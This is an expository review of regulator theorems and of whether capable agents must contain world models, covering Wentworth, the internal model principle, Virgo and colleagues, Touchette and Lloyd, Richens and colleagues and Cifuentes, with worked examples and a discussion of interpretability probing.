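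A weaker conclusion still holds without exact optimality. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces exact optimality with low average regret, where regret is the fraction of the achievable success rate that an agent loses. In the part on memory, the agent bets on whether an event will follow a given series of actions. Suppose the event has a probability of 0.8 after one history and 0.2 after another. After either history, the right bet succeeds 80% of the time and the wrong one 20%, so a wrong bet loses three-quarters of the achievable success rate. An agent with the same memory after both histories has to bet with the same probabilities after both, so its chances of betting wrongly after each add up to one. Its average regret across the two histories is therefore at least 0.375. Any agent with lower average regret must remember something that distinguishes the histories.

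This argument applies to agents that act at random. It does not assume a penalty for using memory, so it sets a minimum for what the agent remembers but no maximum. It is also weak when the histories are similar. If the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, confusing the two histories would produce an average regret of only about 0.02. Nayebi makes the related point that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions that its goals never test. A good but imperfect regulator therefore has to remember the large differences that matter to its tasks, which is a more believable requirement than storing the exact posterior.

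### Objections to the third revision

*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* calls the result an obvious corollary of the minimal map theorem. By that theorem, the posterior is the smallest summary of X that keeps all its information about S. Wentworth refers to the theorem in explaining his proof, so the criticism is fair, but it concerns only the novelty of the result. He added a reason for a regulator to keep all that information. He later wrote that he "at least somewhat" endorsed the post's criticism as applied to his own version.

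The post's other objection is that a regulator only needs to model utility. If the goal is fixed, a regulator that can predict the utility of each policy does not need to predict anything else about the world. The post connects this to model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards how good its options are without learning how its environment works. The objection is right for a fixed goal, as in the case of the bookseller who only deals with washing. It does not contradict Wentworth's theorem, because in a rich set of problems the expected utilities of all the actions are enough to identify the posterior.

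However, *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* goes too far in calling a model of utility "minimally sufficient". The expected cost of leaving the washing out is 0.2 when the chance of rain is 0.1 and 0.6 when it is 0.3, so a model of utility would distinguish the two cases. The bookseller's two-valued note does not distinguish them, but it still leads to the best decision every time. For a single decision, storing which action is best is enough.

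The same post sketches a proof of the internal model principle for a simple feedback loop, in which a controller responds to the difference between a reference signal and the system's output. This error disappears over time only if the loop contains the reference signal as a mathematical factor. To hold a room at a constant temperature with no lasting error, the loop needs an integrator, a component that adds up past errors and can keep supplying a steady output after the error reaches zero. The student doubted that this was interesting, since it only shows that one notion of "containing a model" is equivalent to another. The principle is at least a claim about the loop's structure, unlike the good regulator theorem. However, an integrator represents only the general form of the signal and contains no posterior over states.

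The most serious objection is to Wentworth's conclusion that M "definitely has to store exactly the posterior". *Natural Abstraction* replies that the values of M are only labels. The bookseller's note has 1, 2 or 3 on it, and the same note would work just as well if the chances of rain were 0.05, 0.4 and 0.9. Someone who found the note could not work out the chance of rain without knowing how the bookseller's readings relate to the weather. The note could also be a list of instructions that never mentions rain, such as "leave the washing, cover the books".

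*Natural Abstraction* therefore attributes the posterior to the whole agent, meaning M and the policy that turns it into actions. This is more accurate, but it requires an agent that can act optimally for every possible utility function. From the bookseller's note and policy, an observer can tell only whether the chance of rain is below 0.2, between 0.2 and 0.5, or above 0.5. The observer would need to see decisions with many more thresholds to recover the exact figures.

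Wentworth's theorem thus establishes an internal model, in the sense that someone who knows the system can recover the posterior from M. But M models only the system's present state. The decision problems fix in advance how the outcome depends on the regulator's actions, and M contains no information about that dependence. The bookseller's policy reflects the fact that a cover keeps books dry, but the note would be the same whether the bookseller understood this or had merely learned which instruction to follow.

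## Must an agent that controls its environment contain a world model?

A world model, unlike the bookseller's note, includes the effects of actions, so an agent can use it to plan. This matters in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because researchers want to use a system's abilities to predict what it contains.

### From regulators to neural networks

In the comments on Wentworth's post, one reader concluded that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use models of their environments. The reader expected training to favour the parts of a network that make nearly optimal decisions. If information arrives in stages, those parts must compress and store the early information. If the tasks are varied enough, the stored information will cover everything in the environment that affects those tasks. Wentworth called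 this basically correct, but said that applying the theorem to a particular network would require carefully matching the network's parts to the theorem's variables.

The inference holds only if real networks meet Wentworth's conditions at least roughly. The penalty on storage is the most doubtful condition, because a large network may have room to memorise much of its training data. The word "use" also goes beyond the theorem, which concerns only what the regulator stores.

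Another gap is that Wentworth's theorem yields a model of the system's state, not of its laws. Another reader suggested treating the training data as the early observations and the network's weights as the stored summary. If the unknown "state" then includes the environment's fixed laws, a posterior over it would be a world model. But the tasks would have to be varied enough that any difference in those laws changed the best action in at least one task.

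Wentworth's forum post *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* describes the more ambitious aim of proving that any system that steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very probably has an internal world model and a search process. Wentworth had not proved this when the post appeared. Some authors nevertheless credit the 1970 theorem with a similar result. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) states the theorem as a requirement that a regulator "contain a good approximation" of its system, which Conant and Ashby did not prove.

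### The internal model principle

Francis and Wonham published the internal model principle, which Thobani criticised, in 1976 as a result about feedback controllers. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives a simple version in which a controller makes a device track a signal from an outside source. He assumes that the whole system settles into a pattern fixed by the source and that tracking is then perfect. He also assumes that the controller responds to the outside only when there is an error, and that the source's state could be worked out from the controller's successive states. Once the error is zero, the controller runs on its own, so its present state determines all its later ones. If two states of the source shared a controller state, the controller's later states would be the same after both, and the two could not be told apart. The controller's states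 must therefore match the source's states one-to-one and change in step with them. This is a model of how something changes over time, which is more than the 1970 theorem provides, but the assumptions are demanding. A thermostat that switches the heating on and off never holds the error at exactly zero, and Wonham leaves such controllers to future work. The controller also has no effect on the source, so the model does not cover the effects of the controller's actions.

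### Beliefs that an observer assigns

Virgo and colleagues avoid these assumptions by defining a model differently. They treat the agent and its environment as two coupled machines. At each step, the agent's internal state determines its action. The action and the environment's current state determine the environment's next state and a sensor reading. That reading and the agent's current state determine the agent's next state.

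An observer then chooses a good set, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a regulating set, which is a non-empty set of combinations that the two machines never leave once they are in it.

The regulating set also supplies the model. For each state of the agent, the observer lists the environment states that occur with it in the regulating set, and treats the list as what the agent believes possible. After the agent acts and receives a sensor reading, the list for its next state must include every environment state that the previous list, the action and the reading do not rule out. It may include others, because Virgo and colleagues allow the agent to forget.

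They mention a thermostat only to illustrate a good set, temperatures from 19 to 25°C, but a simplified thermostat shows how the rest works. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step with the heating on and cools by one degree per step with it off. The thermostat turns the heating on at 20°C or below and off at 24°C or above, and otherwise leaves it alone. The table gives the thermostat's beliefs under two possible regulating sets.

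| Heating | Beliefs under a small regulating set | Beliefs under the largest regulating set |
|---|---|---|
| On | 20–23°C | 19–24°C |
| Off | 21–24°C | 20–25°C |

With the small set and the heating on, the temperature must be between 21 and 24°C after one more step of heating. If the sensor reports 24°C or above, only 24°C remains possible. The thermostat switches off, and 24°C is on the list for "off". If the sensor reports a temperature between the two thresholds, then 21, 22 and 23°C remain possible. The heating stays on, and the list for "on" contains all three, along with 20°C, which the person could have excluded.

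The general proof is short because a set's lists pass this test if and only if the machines never leave the set. The regulating set also lies inside the good set, so everything the agent believes possible counts as success. The theorem therefore covers every good regulator, including those with surplus complexity or partial information. It assumes discrete time and no randomness, and Virgo and colleagues say the extension to random systems is not obvious.

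Feedback is part of the setup, so the theorem covers a thermostat without the workarounds that Harwood needed. But the model it assigns to the thermostat contains very little. Under the small regulating set, "on" rules out only 24°C and "off" rules out only 20°C. An observer who chooses a different regulating set changes the beliefs assigned to the thermostat without changing the device. The observer's description of the room includes the fact that heating adds a degree per step, but the thermostat stores only whether the heating is on. Kennaway's point that there is no model inside a thermostat therefore largely holds.

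A doorstop is an even simpler case. It has only one state, so the beliefs attributed to it never change, and Virgo and colleagues call its model trivial. They contrast it with a detective, whose state changes in complicated ways as clues come in. They reasonably insist that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real, even though the interpretation belongs to the observer. But a theorem that a doorstop satisfies cannot show that a particular AI system contains a world model. Virgo and colleagues also reject Conant and Ashby's advice to start designing a regulator by building a model.

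### How much information control requires

A theorem that Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published in 2004 gives a minimum for the information a regulator must use. It compares regulators with "blind" policies, which choose actions without any information about the system's state. Let S be the state before the action R, and S′ the state afterwards. Then

H(S) − H(S′) ≤ B + I(S;R),

where I(S;R) is the mutual information between state and action, and B is the largest reduction in entropy that a blind policy could achieve from any starting distribution.

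*Proof Explained*, a forum post about the theorem, shows why this holds. On the occasions when a regulator takes one particular action, it acts exactly like a blind policy that always takes that action, so it reduces entropy over those occasions by at most B. Averaging over actions gives H(S|R) − H(S′|R) ≤ B. The inequality follows because H(S) exceeds H(S|R) by the mutual information, and H(S′) is at least H(S′|R).

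The post's main example uses a random string of five bits. If the regulator guesses the string correctly, the string becomes 00000, and otherwise it stays the same. A regulator that sees the first four bits and always guesses 1 for the last reduces the entropy from 5 bits to about 2.83, a reduction of 2.17 bits. B is one bit here, so the regulator must use at least 1.17 bits of information. It uses four, so the bound can be loose. If a wrong guess instead scrambles the string, B is zero, and a test on strings ending in 1 gives a bound of exactly four bits.

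Comparing regulators with blind policies, which ignore the state of the system, deals well with the master key. The 1970 theorem counted that key as a model, but using the same key every time is a blind policy, so its success doesn't show what the person knows about the locks. Only a regulator that does better than blind policies must use information about the state. But the theorem covers only knowledge of the state, and *Proof Explained* leaves open whether a regulator must also know the effects of its actions.

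Ruffini proposes a definition that can include those effects. He treats the regulator and the world as computer programs, and says that the regulator contains an internal model if the shortest possible description of the world's program is shorter when the regulator's program is known. Any shared structure beyond a small margin of error counts, so the amount of shared structure is more informative than whether the regulator qualifies as containing a model.

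### Recovering a world model from choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a result about the effects of actions. They define a world model as an estimate, with limited error, of the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. This standard is stricter than requiring a deterministic policy, which they do not regard as meaningful evidence of a model.

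They assume a finite environment with fixed probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the state in full, has at least two actions and does not choose at random. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as eventually reaching one state and then moving directly to another, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

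Suppose that a key opens a stiff lock on 30% of turns, and that the agent can always lock it again. An observer gives the agent the goal of turning the key ten times and either opening the lock at most k times or opening it more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one alternative. The chance of at most two openings is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%, so a perfect agent switches to the first alternative when k reaches 3. From this, the observer can infer that the probability of opening the lock is near 3/10. The agent would also switch at 3 if the probability were 0.35, but with 100 turns it would switch at 30 for a probability of 0.30 and at 35 for a probability of 0.35.

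Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole world model. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, then

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Each turn of the key adds two steps, so 100 turns make a goal of depth 201. At that depth, we can estimate the lock's probability to within 0.046 from a flawless agent's choices. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate would need a depth of 2,001 for the same guarantee. Even such a poor agent's choices reveal something, because it has to avoid almost hopeless alternatives. Rare events are harder to recover, since at depth 201 the estimate for an outcome with a probability of 0.001 can be off by about three times that probability.

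This result goes beyond Wentworth's because Richens and colleagues' procedure needs only the agent's choices, whereas interpreting the bookseller's note took outside knowledge of the weather. Varying k also provides many thresholds, which the bookseller's two jobs did not.

The result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate goals. If success depends only on the next state, the agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to work. Its choice shows only that the other actions are no better, which is also true in an environment where all actions have identical effects. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent's choices place no limits on any individual probability in this case. Conant and Ashby's regulator acts once and produces one outcome, so their setup was unlikely to yield a world model.

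### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes, so the average probability of a possible outcome was at least 0.2. They trained ten agents on each of 11 amounts of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement.

The mean error was 0.171 for agents with 500 steps of experience and goals of depth 10. It fell to 0.031 with 10,000 steps and depths of 200 or more. Experience mattered more than depth. Raising the depth to 600 for the least experienced agents reduced the error only to 0.155, while raising experience to 10,000 steps at depth 10 reduced it to 0.066. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked because the agents did well on average.

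This result is encouraging for the procedure but is weak evidence about agents in general, because the agents tested were model-based. They estimated the transition probabilities from experience and used them to choose actions. The procedure had no access to those estimates, so the experiment shows that it can recover a model known to be there, but not that an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one.

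### Randomness and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The first extension covers agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would always achieve at least half the best success rate, yet its choices would reveal nothing.

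Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. With the stiff lock, the observer can have the agent choose between opening it on one turn and failing several times in a row. If the agent prefers one opening to four straight failures, but three straight failures to one opening, the probability that a turn opens the lock is between about 0.276 and 0.318. With these goals, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, compared with 1/√n in the original bound.

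The second extension shows that the theorem also holds in environments that the agent cannot fully observe, even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that, after the first action, the agent can do as well as possible on the test goals by moving at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually reach the right state by chance. It only has to decide which alternative is more likely, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals referred to the agent's observations instead, an optimal agent might not need to know the hidden probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

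These cases show how much the result depends on the choice of goals. The test goals are close to questions about probabilities, so an agent that handles all of them well must have the answers. Richens and colleagues reply that their proof needs only a small set of simple goals and that other sets would probably work too. It is unclear whether ordinary tasks include such a set, and Wentworth's richness condition faces the same difficulty.

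### Storing a model and using it

An agent may not use the world model that can be recovered from it. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that a world model exists in the agent's policy, "not its specific use", for example in planning. They also make no claim about what the agent knows. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, and an observer could extract the probabilities from it, although nothing in the table would calculate a prediction.

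Such a table would be impractically large for any interesting environment, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes notes. An agent of realistic size needs a more compact way to choose its actions, and a world model is an obvious candidate. This is a good reason to expect a world model, but the argument relies on limited storage, as Wentworth's does, and neither theorem about general agents includes it.

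Richens and colleagues nevertheless conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is right if it means that a general agent must acquire the information in a world model. But it does not rule out model-free training, which could produce that information without anyone designing a component to hold it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained to simulate the environments of AI agents. To support its case that research on agents has neglected world modelling, the paper cites a 2025 proof that general agents must have learned a world model. But if capable agents acquire a world model however they are trained, the proof gives no particular reason to train a separate one.

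Richens and colleagues hope to extract world models from capable agents and use them to check whether plans are safe. The theorem helps because better agents yield more accurate models. But even their small test environment had 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and they acknowledge that more scalable methods are needed.

To find out what a network stores, researchers have to look inside it. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, they fit a "probe" that translates a network's activations into features of the world. Richens and colleagues cite 2022 work by Li and others that recovered the board position in a game. Researchers can then alter the internal representation and check whether the network acts as if the board had changed. If it does, its choices depend on the representation, which is better evidence of use than anything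 in the theorems.

Probing has two weaknesses as evidence for a world model. A board position is a state, so finding one in a network does not show that the network also represents how moves change the board. And because researchers train the probe, part of the model may be in the probe rather than the network. But a probe can find knowledge that an agent fails to act on, perhaps because the agent plans badly, and Richens and colleagues' procedure could miss that knowledge.
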